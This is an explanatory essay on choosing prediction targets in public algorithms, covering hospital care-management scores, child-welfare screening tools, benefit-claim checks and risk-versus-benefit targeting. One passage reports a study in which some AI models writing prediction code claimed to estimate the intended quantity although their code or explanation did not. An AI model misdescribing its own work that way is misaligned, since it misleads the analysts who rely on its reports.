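Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses attention from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their primary care doctor. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to help decide who gets a place. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used commercial product of this kind. Government agencies use similar software, and the industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

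The researchers obtained the scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. If a patient scored above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically put them forward for the programme. If a patient scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it asked their doctor to consider enrolling them. The software did not use race as an input.

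At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic illnesses than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Laboratory results also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia in Black patients than in white patients with the same score.

Yet the software was good at predicting what it was trained to predict, a patient's total medical costs in the following year. Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The scores were therefore calibrated by race for cost, and anyone who audited them against cost would have passed them.

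The illness gap arose because Black patients received less care for the same level of illness. Their care cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues couldn't separate the causes but list several likely ones. Even insured patients may struggle to see a doctor if they lack transport or can't take time off work. Some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors may treat Black patients differently. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

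As with arrests, selecting people by a poor proxy can be unfair even when the predictions are accurate. Suppose a health system spends $5,000 a year on each chronic illness of a white patient and $4,000 on each chronic illness of a Black patient, and the programme takes everyone with predicted costs of at least $20,000 a year. Even if every prediction is exactly right, a Black patient needs five chronic illnesses to qualify, 25% more than the four a white patient needs.

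The true gap may be larger than the recorded gap, because the records include only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed, and people who see doctors less often are more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses.

Obermeyer and colleagues also estimated that removing the gap would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This much-quoted figure comes from a simulation that swapped healthier white patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no software would have in advance, and it did not bring in sicker white patients from below the cutoff. A better target would probably raise the Black share by less.

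### Three targets for the same patients

To find out how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients with the same method. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic illnesses would flare up during the year. The researchers then used each model to score patients they had held back from training, and looked at the 3% with the highest scores.

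| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' performance as similar, since each did reasonably well at finding patients with the outcomes the others predicted. But the Black share of the top group was nearly twice as high under the illness model as under the total-cost model. They call this kind of distortion label choice bias. A hospital that judged the models by overall accuracy might see little reason to prefer one, and would decide who got help without realizing it.

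The two models differ somewhat more than "similar" suggests. The illness model's top group had 14.8% of the active chronic illnesses and the cost model's had 10.5%, so choosing the illness model would cover about 40% more illness. Some white patients would benefit from that choice too.

There is a reasonable case for predicting cost, because insurers record it accurately for everyone, sicker people generally cost more, and the programmes exist partly to save money. The choice was also standard. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading products, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. However, the programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on things like primary care. Even a hospital that cared only about its budget would therefore have a reason to predict avoidable costs instead. Doing so raised the Black share from 14.1%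 to 21.0% in this experiment. Both arguments assume that the patients with the greatest need will benefit most from the programme, which may be false.

After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on almost 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and found the same problem. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the inputs and the training method but changed the target to an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This was a test, and in 2019 the researchers still hoped to put the improvements into a later version of the product. A large improvement was also to be expected, because the new target and the measure of success both counted illness.

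A later paper, *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, argues that the original software would have passed a conventional validity test, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. But the result depends on whether the testers want to measure use or need. Cost is a good measure of use but a poor one of need, and comparing it with chronic illness, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, is a fairly conventional way to check a measure of need.

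### Predicting one thing while hoping for another

Two of the researchers, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, later made the point more generally in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021). They argue that algorithms trained on a badly measured proxy can reproduce racial bias and spread it more widely, and that this bias is harder to detect than other kinds. One reason is that people usually test a model on the same kind of records it was trained on.

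Their title adapts that of a 1975 article by the management scholar Steven Kerr, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Kerr gave the example of universities, which hoped that professors would teach well but promoted them mainly for research. Professors who neglected their students were responding sensibly to these rewards. Kerr thought such mismatches arose partly because managers are drawn to objective criteria, and it is easier to count publications than to judge teaching.

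Model training carries a similar risk. The hospital hopes the model will find sick patients, but the training procedure is set up to reduce errors in predicting cost. Unlike a professor, who can care about teaching without being rewarded for it, the procedure optimizes nothing else.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, defended the organisations Kerr had criticised. They pointed out that many organisations must serve conflicting goals. A police department may present itself as a crime-fighting force while its officers spend much of their time on something closer to social work. Rewarding only crime-fighting would harm the officers and the public. They wanted organisations to train people to handle inconsistent demands, because no reward system could remove the inconsistency.

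A public body can defend letting software predict an imperfect target, such as whatever the records contain, if capable staff make the final decision and account for what the prediction leaves out. This defence fails if the staff can't tell what is missing, or if they follow the score anyway.

### Removal from home as a sign of maltreatment

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has faced this problem in child welfare. State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the law defines it. For other reports, most of which concern neglect, call screeners decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20.

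Screeners want to know whether a child is in danger, but much maltreatment happens out of sight. Andrus and Gilbert (2019) point out in *Towards a Just Theory of Measurement* that abuse and neglect are hard to confirm unless a child dies or nearly dies. Those cases are too few to train a model with hundreds of inputs, so the developers used two events that the county recorded much more often. One model predicted whether a court would order the child's removal from home within two years. The other predicted whether someone would report the child again if the county didn't investigate the first time.

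The screener saw only the highest score that any child in the report received from either model. In an example from *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the older of a family's two children scores 12 for removal and 15 for another report, and the younger scores 7 and 11, so the screener sees 15.

The county dropped the re-referral model in late 2018. Vaithianathan and colleagues, who developed the tool, explain that a high score could reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept calling about the same complaint. Black children are also more overrepresented among initial reports than at any later stage, so predicting reports tended to overstate their share of the risk. Screeners found the high-scoring cases less convincing. When the developers compared scores with hospital injury records, the re-referral model added nothing to the removal model.

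With removal as the only target, the family in the example would have a score of 12, which could change what happens next. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the county's software now recommends no investigation when the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven. It makes no recommendation either way for a score of 15. The facts about the family and the predictions about removal would be the same in both cases.

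Re-referral had one advantage, in that it was recorded even for families the county had not investigated. The developers trained the second version only on the 45,801 of 82,211 cases that the county had investigated. It therefore predicts what would happen to a child after an investigation, on the assumption that families the screeners dismissed would have followed a similar pattern if investigated.

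The case for removal is that it is a serious event which usually follows an investigation and requires a judge's approval, so it is much less likely than a phone call to result from a neighbour's grudge. But removal is also an action by the authorities, so a child whose family improves with the county's help is labelled "no", as is an abused child whom nobody finds. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that such models may predict how institutions will respond rather than the underlying danger.

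To test this, they linked the county's records to those of the hospital that treats most local children. The odds ratios in the table compare the odds of a hospital visit for children in high-risk reports with the odds for other children. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Reason for hospital visit | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.23 | 1.60 |
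| Suicide | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 0.90 | 1.68 |

Children in high-risk reports had more injuries, which supports the tool. But the relationship was weaker for Black children, so a high score is less informative about their risk of injury. Vaithianathan and colleagues also tested whether the score predicted cancer, which a measure of maltreatment shouldn't do. They found no strong link across all children and concluded that the tool identifies only the risk of abuse-related injuries. Among children who weren't Black, however, the ratio for cancer was statistically significant and slightly higher than the ratio for abuse. The estimate is imprecise, so this could be due to chance. Or high-scoring families may differ in some other way that affects hospital visits, which would also make the injury figures weaker evidence for the tool.

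Removals themselves may also depend on race. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, cite Michigan research which found that, among children with the same potential for future maltreatment, calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children. If Allegheny's removals followed that pattern, even a perfect predictor of removal would overstate the danger to Black children relative to white children.

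Despite this, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps narrowed after the county introduced the tool. The share of reports investigated had been 11 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, and the tool reduced that gap by about 3 points. The gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48%. A flawed target can have this effect if the earlier decisions were even more unequal. Before the tool, screeners were 6 points more likely to send an investigator for a report about a Black child than for one about a white child with the same score, so the gap narrowed when they followed the score more closely.

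Two of the paper's three authors helped build the tool. The paper also reports that wrong decisions became rarer for both races, but it uses later removals to determine which decisions were wrong. Any bias in removals would affect both the tool and this test of it. The findings on racial gaps don't have this problem, because investigations and removals can be counted by race without judging which were right.

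Allegheny County still uses the tool. The county's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". A parent could not tell from that description that the target is removal by a court.

### Severe harm in New York

New York City chose a target closer to what people fear, which is severe harm to a child. Its Administration for Children's Services has used a score since 2018 to identify children at high risk of such harm. According to Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), the model has 279 inputs and was trained on cases in 2013 and 2014 that ended with a child being severely harmed.

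Predicting severe harm avoids treating every removal as proof of danger, but it doesn't answer every complaint. Defector's strongly critical article objects that the inputs include the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age and whether a parent was abused as a child. Some of these inputs may indicate poverty more than cruelty. The agency's technical audit found substantial variation between racial and ethnic groups, which the agency attributes partly to real differences. The agency also says the scores only help staff prioritise cases for review. A family that draws attention because of its neighbourhood could still object, even if severe harm were the right thing to predict.

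### Incorrect claims and benefit fraud

The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most welfare benefits in the United Kingdom, has used a model to pick out claims for checking. The model's target was incorrect claims, although people often describe this as fraud detection. A claim can be wrong because the claimant lied, misread a question or forgot to report a new job, or because an official made a mistake. Fraud requires dishonesty, and a record of a wrong payment doesn't show whether the claimant was dishonest.

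Suppose 50 of every 1,000 claimants with steady wages submit an incorrect claim, and 40 of those 50 are lying. Of every 1,000 claimants whose hours change each week, 100 submit an incorrect claim, but only 20 are lying. A model that accurately predicted incorrect claims would rate the claimants with irregular hours as twice as risky, although they commit half as much fraud.

The department could reply that an overpayment costs taxpayers the same whether or not the claimant lied. Finding an honest mistake early can also save a claimant from building up a large debt. This argument is good if selection leads to a phone call to check some figures, but much weaker if officials suspend payments or treat the claimant as a suspect, because the model does not predict whether the claimant was dishonest.

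### Whether people correct a poor target

People make the final decision in all these systems except the automatic part of the hospital's process, so they could in principle make up for a poor target. Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether doctors did. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had enrolled the same number at each score but chosen them at random. The researchers say doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but by their own test the difference could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.83).

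A better target could have selected a much sicker group without changing how many patients joined at each score. Choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made the group 26.9% Black and covered 6.4% of all active chronic illnesses. The patients who actually joined accounted for 3.3% of those illnesses, about the same as the 3.4% expected under random choice. Doctors may be only partly to blame for this, because enrolment also depended on things like which clinic a patient used.

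Evidence from Allegheny is more encouraging at first sight. During the tool's first year, a fault caused it to display some wrong scores. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they hadn't seen, more closely than the wrong scores they were shown. Supervisors also overrode about a quarter of the recommendations to investigate high-scoring reports.

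But a miscalculated score is easier to notice than a poor target. Screeners could see many of the records that went into the calculation, so a score that didn't fit the family's history would look odd. If removals were biased by race, a correctly calculated score would reproduce that bias and look normal. In interviews that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises, many screeners also knew little about how the tool worked and didn't know which data it used, and some felt pressure to follow it.

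For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of workers discussed and decided on 207 reports of maltreatment. The county randomly gave some teams access to a score that, like Allegheny's, predicted a child's removal from home within two years. These teams discussed each report before looking at the score.

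When the score matched their own judgment, workers accepted it and moved on. They found middling scores useless, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When the score didn't match, they usually explained it away, saying that it relied too much on a family's history, overweighted factors such as alcohol, or missed the context. These were often fair points, because the score didn't use the new report. One worker noted that a family with no history might score 1 even though the mother had just injured the child.

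The score changed only two decisions. In both, workers had planned to take no further action but decided to investigate the report after seeing a score of 16 or 20. Across all decisions, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between the score and whether the team chose to investigate.

Workers complained about the score's inputs but said little about what it predicted, and none of their three kinds of objection was that removal is the wrong thing to predict. This is understandable, given that some admitted they hadn't read the training materials. Their scepticism limited any harm from a poor target, but it would have limited the good from an excellent one just as much. The study covers one county soon after the tool was introduced, and the workers knew researchers were recording them, so teams that are more experienced or unobserved may behave differently.

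Staff who are meant to correct a target need to know what it is and something about what it misses. A doctor who sees "high predicted cost" has more reason to ask whether the patient has been getting enough care than a doctor who sees only "high risk".

### When a proxy is good enough

A proxy doesn't have to match the construct exactly. If a programme has 50 places, the proxy only has to put roughly the right 50 people at the top. As with unsolved crimes, a shortfall that is the same for everyone does little harm to a ranking.

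A proxy becomes a problem when the gap between it and the construct differs across groups of people. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that researchers often assume proxy labels differ from the true ones only by random noise, but that the differences are systematic in many settings, such as when arrests are used to measure offending. Random errors mostly average out when a model learns from thousands of cases, while systematic errors become part of the rule it learns.

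Before adopting a system, an agency can check whether the choice of target changes who is selected. It can train a model on each plausible target, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, and compare the lists of people selected. If the lists differ, the agency can compare people just above the cutoff across groups, using a measure outside the training data, such as laboratory results or hospital injuries. A high overall correlation between models isn't enough to show that they select similar people, since the three hospital models were highly correlated and still chose very different groups.

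How good the proxy has to be also depends on what officials do with the score. Allegheny uses its score to decide whom to investigate, and hides it from the investigators who visit the family. A wrongly high score can still subject a family to a frightening visit, but it can't directly influence the decision to remove a child. The same score would need much stronger evidence if a judge used it in a custody hearing.

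How officials would choose without a score matters too, because they would also rely on imperfect signs. Many American agencies use questionnaires that caseworkers fill in by hand. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes a California study that compared the 7% of children whom a predictive model rated most at risk with an equally large group selected using a questionnaire. Agencies later confirmed abuse for 33.0% of the model's group and 12.8% of the questionnaire's. The model did better on more than one outcome, although child welfare agencies recorded all of them.

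The best way to avoid that circularity is a randomised trial that measures something the agency doesn't control. Some trials only partly do this. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County and found that showing supervisors a risk score led to more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk. Fewer reports of maltreatment followed, with no sign of wider racial gaps. The children may have been safer, but a report also depends on somebody noticing and calling. Confirmed cases are even harder to interpret. Eiermann (2024) found that confirmed maltreatment among investigated children fell by around 1% when counties adopted risk tools, which could mean less maltreatment, less detection or a different mix of families under investigation.

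*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial in Larimer County, Colorado, in which teams handled 4,681 reports and could see a score for the risk of removal in a randomly chosen subset. Children in the cases with a score had fewer hospital stays for injuries. Rittenhouse and colleagues read the results as a sign that the score freed workers to concentrate on other parts of the allegations, so the benefit may have come from people using the score alongside information it lacked. The trial is good evidence that a score for removal can help children in practice. It does not show whether a score for something else would help them more, because all the scores had the same target.

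## Predicting risk, need or benefit

The scores in Allegheny, Larimer and Douglas Counties all estimate how likely a child is to end up in foster care, but a county with too few investigators needs to know where a visit would do the most good. An investigation may change a great deal for one family and nothing for another with the same score. Even if the scores predicted a perfect measure of harm to children, the county would still not know which families a visit would help most.

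### Four quantities

Statisticians have a compact notation for the problem. Let *Y* be the recorded outcome, with 1 for a bad event and 0 for its absence. *Y*(0) is the outcome if the public body does nothing, and *Y*(1) is the outcome if it acts. The benefit of acting is the difference, *Y*(0) − *Y*(1). (Researchers who study good outcomes, such as income, subtract the other way round.)

*Y* equals *Y*(1) if the agency helped someone and *Y*(0) if it didn't. Nobody can observe the other value, called the counterfactual outcome, so nobody can observe one person's benefit. Researchers can estimate only an average benefit, by comparing people who got help with similar people who didn't.

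Suppose a programme has one place and three applicants. The figures are the average risks for people like each of them.

| Applicant | Risk without help | Risk with help | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

If nobody gets help, the expected number of bad outcomes is 1.60. Ranking by risk gives the place to A and lowers that number to 1.55, while ranking by benefit gives it to B and lowers the number to 1.30. This difference can arise even when both rankings use perfectly accurate predictions.

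"Need" can mean how badly someone will do without help, and in that sense A has the greatest need. It can also mean how much someone would benefit from help, since we don't usually say that people need a medicine that won't work on them. In that sense B needs the place more. An agency that promises to serve "those in greatest need" hasn't specified which list it will use.

### When past decisions change the records

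Now suppose the agency has always helped people like B. Because the help lowers their risk, the agency's records show 0.20 for them, below C's 0.30. A model trained on those records ranks B last, as if B did not need the help.

Partial help causes a milder version of the same error. If the agency helped a share *s* of people like B, their recorded risk is 0.50 − 0.30*s*. If it never helped people like C, B's recorded risk falls below C's once *s* exceeds two thirds.

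Rich Caruana and colleagues' *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that relied on the model might have sent them home. Their death rate was lower because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care.

Builders who want to predict *Y*(0) can train the model only on people the agency didn't help. This works under two conditions:

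- **The file contains everything that affected both the decision and the outcome.** Suppose 100 families have identical files, but the callers sounded alarmed about 50 of them, and screeners investigated all of those. Without an investigation, 70% of the children in the alarming cases would have come to harm, and 30% of the others. The true risk for that file is 50%, but the families nobody investigated show only 30%.
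- **The agency left some people of every kind without help.** If a court has jailed every defendant charged with murder, no file shows what such a defendant does when free.

Zhang and Coston asked 11 AI models, six older and five newer, to write prediction software, and the models often failed to make this correction. Each model answered 30 separate requests for every combination of setting and wording. The table shows how often the code used an accepted method for estimating *Y*(0) in each setting.

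| Setting | No hint: older / newer models | Request describes the intervention and purpose: older / newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% / 23% | 51% / 100% |
| Healthcare | 0% / 2% | 57% / 99% |
| Job training | 20% / 78% | 51% / 99% |

The job-training data come from a study that researchers have reanalysed many times to test methods of causal inference. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better there because their training text included that literature. If so, the 78% is weak evidence of how they would handle an agency's own files.

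The newer models often described the problem but left it in the code, as in 57% of their child-welfare responses when the request gave no hint. Most of those responses warned that the predictions did not describe what would happen without intervention, so a careful reader would not have been misled. The older models were more misleading. When requests described the setting, about 8% of their responses claimed to estimate the intended quantity although the code didn't or the explanation misdescribed it.

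Even when the request told the models to train only on people who had not received the intervention, just 21% of the newer models' correct responses named any condition the method depends on. An analyst reading those responses would rarely have learned about a problem like the alarmed callers.

The healthcare failures probably matter less than one would expect from the 2%. Only about 0.9% of the patients in that dataset had enrolled in the programme, so leaving them out would barely change most predictions. Child-welfare agencies investigate a much larger share of reports.

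A more important limit is that Zhang and Coston treated *Y*(0) as the right answer throughout. For job training, they assumed the programme was meant for the people with the lowest expected earnings, though they acknowledged that such programmes can instead be meant for the people who would gain most. A model could therefore get a perfect score by accurately reproducing the list that puts A first.

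### When prediction is enough

Some decisions require only a prediction. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Obermeyer called these "prediction policy problems" in a 2015 paper of that name. Their example is deciding whether to take an umbrella. We already know how useful an umbrella is in wet and dry weather, and carrying one doesn't affect the weather, so we only need to know the chance of rain. They contrast this with deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought, which depends on whether dancing causes rain.

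"Prediction Policy Problems" uses hip and knee replacements as an example of a decision that depends on prediction. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it does little good for a patient who will soon die of something else. A doctor who can predict which patients will die soon can spare them the surgery without first running a trial to find out whether it prolongs life.

The umbrella case works because the benefit rises with the risk. If acting prevents the same share *e* of bad outcomes for everyone, then

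benefit = *e* × risk without action,

and ranking by risk is the same as ranking by benefit. In the example with three applicants, help prevents 6% of bad outcomes for people like A, 60% for people like B and 17% for people like C, so the two rankings come apart. The share needn't be exactly equal for everyone. It only has to vary too little to change the order.

Liu and colleagues accept that some public programmes may meet this condition. In Los Angeles, researchers have used records from several public services to predict who will become homeless, so that outreach workers can offer those people money. If a large subsidy nearly always keeps someone housed, the main difficulty is identifying who would otherwise become homeless.

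Jailing a defendant before trial prevents nearly all offences outside the jail for as long as the detention lasts, whoever the defendant is. Detention also does harm of its own, and it may make offending more likely afterwards. But the PSA's grid is for choosing release conditions, and whether those work is much less certain. For example, a weekly check-in might keep one defendant out of trouble but cause another to lose a job.

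Cook County, Illinois, for a time used PSA scores to recommend supervised release for riskier defendants. Liu and colleagues estimated from past cases how much supervision reduced missed hearings. Supervision seemed to work slightly better for riskier defendants, which supports the county's approach. But the estimated effects were larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or white Hispanic defendants, and a ranking by risk ignores that difference. Supervision was not assigned at random, and Liu and colleagues say their analysis isn't enough to base policy on.

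The evidence on unemployment services is less favourable to prediction. An American programme scored people claiming unemployment benefit from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to stay on it, and required those with high scores to attend employment and training services. Liu and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Dan Black and colleagues, whose model predicted time on benefit better than earlier models in other states. The predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped, so making them more accurate would not have directed the services to the people who gained most.

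### Reminding the students least likely to apply

To estimate benefit, researchers need to compare similar people with and without help, and the most reliable way to get such groups is to assign the help at random. The City University of New York and the behavioural design firm ideas42 did this with reminders for American students, who have to renew their financial aid application every year. In 2017, the university randomly chose half of 25,167 community college students to receive extra texts and emails about renewing. The messages raised the share who filed by the June priority deadline from 37% to 43%.

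Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, asked what would have happened if the university had been able to remind only half of the students. They trained models on part of the data, used them to rank the remaining students, and compared reminded with unreminded students among those each targeting rule would have chosen. Because the reminders were randomly assigned, they could evaluate rules that the university had never used.

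| Which half gets reminders | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Students with the largest benefit, according to a simple model built on predicted filing | About 75% |
| Students with the largest benefit, estimated directly from the trial | About 68% |
| Students chosen at random | 50% |
| Students least likely to file without a reminder | Less than a third |

Choosing the students at greatest risk of missing the deadline was therefore worse than choosing students at random. A text message can prompt a student who was already close to filing, but it is too weak to do much for one who has dropped out. The reminders did have smaller effects on students who were no longer enrolled.

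In the simple model, a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of filing by the same amount. Going from 37% to 43% multiplies the odds by about 1.28. With that multiplier, a 5% chance of filing would rise to 6.3%, a 50% chance to 56%, and a 95% chance to 96%. The gains are largest for students whose chance of filing is near 50%.

The best rule started from a prediction of who would file without a reminder, then used the trial to estimate how benefit varied with that prediction. Direct estimates of benefit did worse because benefit is hard to estimate for small groups. To estimate A's benefit of 0.05 to within 0.02, researchers would need about 3,300 people like A who got help and another 3,300 who didn't.

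I would not, however, conclude that colleges should concentrate on students who are likely to file anyway.

The deadline isn't binding, and a student who would have filed in July counts as a success if a text prompts them to file by June. Some of the measured benefit may come from students filing only a few weeks earlier, and Athey and colleagues' comparison doesn't show whether the extra filers received more aid or stayed in college longer.

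### Giving cash to the poorest

Reminders cost almost nothing, so an agency could simply send them to everyone. Cash is different. Between 2014 and 2017 the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000, roughly nine months of an average household's spending, to households with thatched roofs in randomly chosen villages in western Kenya. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, used 4,749 eligible households from treated and untreated villages to predict two things from facts such as household size and assets. One was how poor a household would be without the money, and the other was how much the money would raise its consumption, assets or income. (Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly.)

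Without the transfer, people in the poorest half of households consumed 45% less than people in the half that would gain most from it. But the transfer raised household consumption by 64% more in the second group. Households with more working-age adults tended to gain more, perhaps because they could spare someone to start a business.

Whom to choose depends on how much more a dollar is worth to a poorer person. Haushofer and colleagues used a standard formula that sets this with a single number, α. When α is zero, a dollar counts the same for everyone, so only the size of the gain matters. As α rises, gains to poorer people count for more. Based on their consumption figures, a planner who must choose either the poorest half or the half that would gain most should choose the poorest only if a dollar counts at least three times as much for someone who has $100 less.

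The published version, by Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), concludes that targeting deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner is "extremely redistributive". That description is a value judgement. Many people would accept a ratio of three to one if the poorer household were skipping meals, though the same ratio may sound extreme when both households are comfortable.

The choice of outcome also matters. On an index of food security, which counts things like days with missed meals, the poorest households gained as much as the households with the largest predicted gains. Haushofer and colleagues give this result less weight because every household got the same sum, so a large family had less per person to spend on food. They prefer total food consumption, on which the poorest households gained less than the other group. But someone who mainly wants fewer people to go hungry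 could reasonably prefer the index.

Each dollar of transfers also added an estimated $2.50 to the local economy, so a household's outcome depended partly on whether its neighbours got cash. The notation *Y*(0) and *Y*(1) assumes no such dependence. Haushofer and colleagues found no strong evidence that some kinds of household predictably gained more than others from their neighbours' money, although their tests were indirect.

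Predictions of benefit can also be much too high. When the researchers replaced their main method with ordinary regression, which many poverty programmes use, the predicted gain for the chosen households was more than twice their actual gain.

### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin

Most public bodies have no trial to learn from, and they predict risk and hope that staff will know what to do about it. Wisconsin has done this since 2012 with its Dropout Early Warning System, which uses more than 40 facts about each pupil to estimate the chance of graduating from high school on time. Schools see a label of low, moderate or high risk, and the state recommends that they attend to the high-risk pupils first.

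Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 pupils whom a prediction system had labelled by risk. The system works by the usual standard for a prediction tool, since roughly 97% of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate and under 70% of those labelled high.

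The researchers tested whether the warnings helped by comparing pupils on either side of a cutoff. Pupils with a predicted chance of graduating just below about 0.755 usually got the "high" label, and those just above it usually got "moderate". Pupils that close together should be alike in everything except the label, so a jump in graduation at the cutoff would be the label's effect. The estimated jump was about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the warnings may have helped a good deal or not at all.

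The comparison covers only pupils near the cutoff, so it provides no evidence about those at the greatest risk. It also measures the effect of the label rather than of any particular kind of help, since one school might respond with tutoring and another with nothing. Help combined with prediction can work. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which an advising programme that used student data raised graduation by 7 points.

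Perdomo and colleagues then ask whether Wisconsin needs individual scores. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts, and once you know which school and district a pupil attends, test scores and other personal details add little to the prediction. They propose sending help to struggling schools, which would be cheaper and easier to explain. Their argument assumes that help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. If so, it doesn't matter much which of those pupils get it.

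That assumption is about benefit, and the Wisconsin data can't confirm it. It would have been wrong for the New York reminders, because the students least likely to file gained the least. It may hold for tutoring, but someone would have to test that. The case for helping whole schools also depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying it to places like New York City.

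### Putting the worst-off first

Giving the place to A could still be right, even though it prevents only a sixth as many bad outcomes as giving it to B. Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. On this view, A should get the place if a benefit to A counts more than six times as much as an equal benefit to B. Few people would give A that much extra weight for having a risk of 0.80 rather than 0.50, but many would choose A if the benefits were closer.

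A might also object for a reason unrelated to totals. Haushofer and colleagues point out that whatever stops the poorest households from making good use of money may be part of why they are poor. A widow with no other adult at home gains less from a cash grant than a couple with grown children. A programme that always chooses the households with the most to gain will pass over the widow, and existing inequalities may grow.

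But this is a better argument for giving the widow a different kind of help than for giving her a grant that does her little good. A steady income, for example, might suit her better than a lump sum. Haushofer and colleagues suggest directing cash to the households that gain most from it and using other programmes to remove the barriers that hold the poorest back. This answers the complaint only if those other programmes exist. Without them, an agency that ranks by benefit leaves the hardest cases, such as A, with no help.

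Ranking by risk also has practical advantages. Ordinary records are often enough to estimate risk, and the public readily understands "the most vulnerable first". Staff may also not trust predictions of benefit. Liu and colleagues report that when researchers gave some caseworkers a tool that recommended the employment programme expected to help each jobseeker most, the caseworkers largely ignored it.

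None of these arguments carries over easily to burdens, because being at high risk doesn't give a defendant a claim to an ankle monitor in the way it gives a homeless person a claim to a flat. If supervision doesn't change what the defendant does, the court has restricted someone's liberty without making anyone safer. Liu and colleagues say that officials who think riskier people deserve more scrutiny should defend that view on moral grounds and not present it as efficiency.

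### Harm done and harm not prevented

The definition of benefit used so far gives equal weight to a harm the state causes and a harm it fails to prevent. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang question this in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022). A doctor who follows the rule "first, do no harm" thinks it worse to kill a patient who would have lived than to withhold a treatment that would have saved one. Someone who agrees needs to know more than the average benefit, because the average offsets one kind of harm against the other.

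Of 100 people like B, 50 have a bad outcome without help and 20 do with it. The programme may save 30 people and harm nobody, or it may save all 50 who would have done badly and harm 20 who would have been fine. Supervision could cause such harm if check-ins during working hours made some defendants lose the jobs that were keeping them out of trouble. Both possibilities, and anything in between, fit the figures.

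Now let each harm the programme causes count *k* times as much as a harm it prevents. Per 100 people, the programme's value is

number saved − *k* × number harmed.

If *k* is 1, both stories give 30. If *k* is 3, the first still gives 30, but the second gives 50 − 60 = −10, so the programme does more harm than good. The worst case is negative when *k* is above 2.5.

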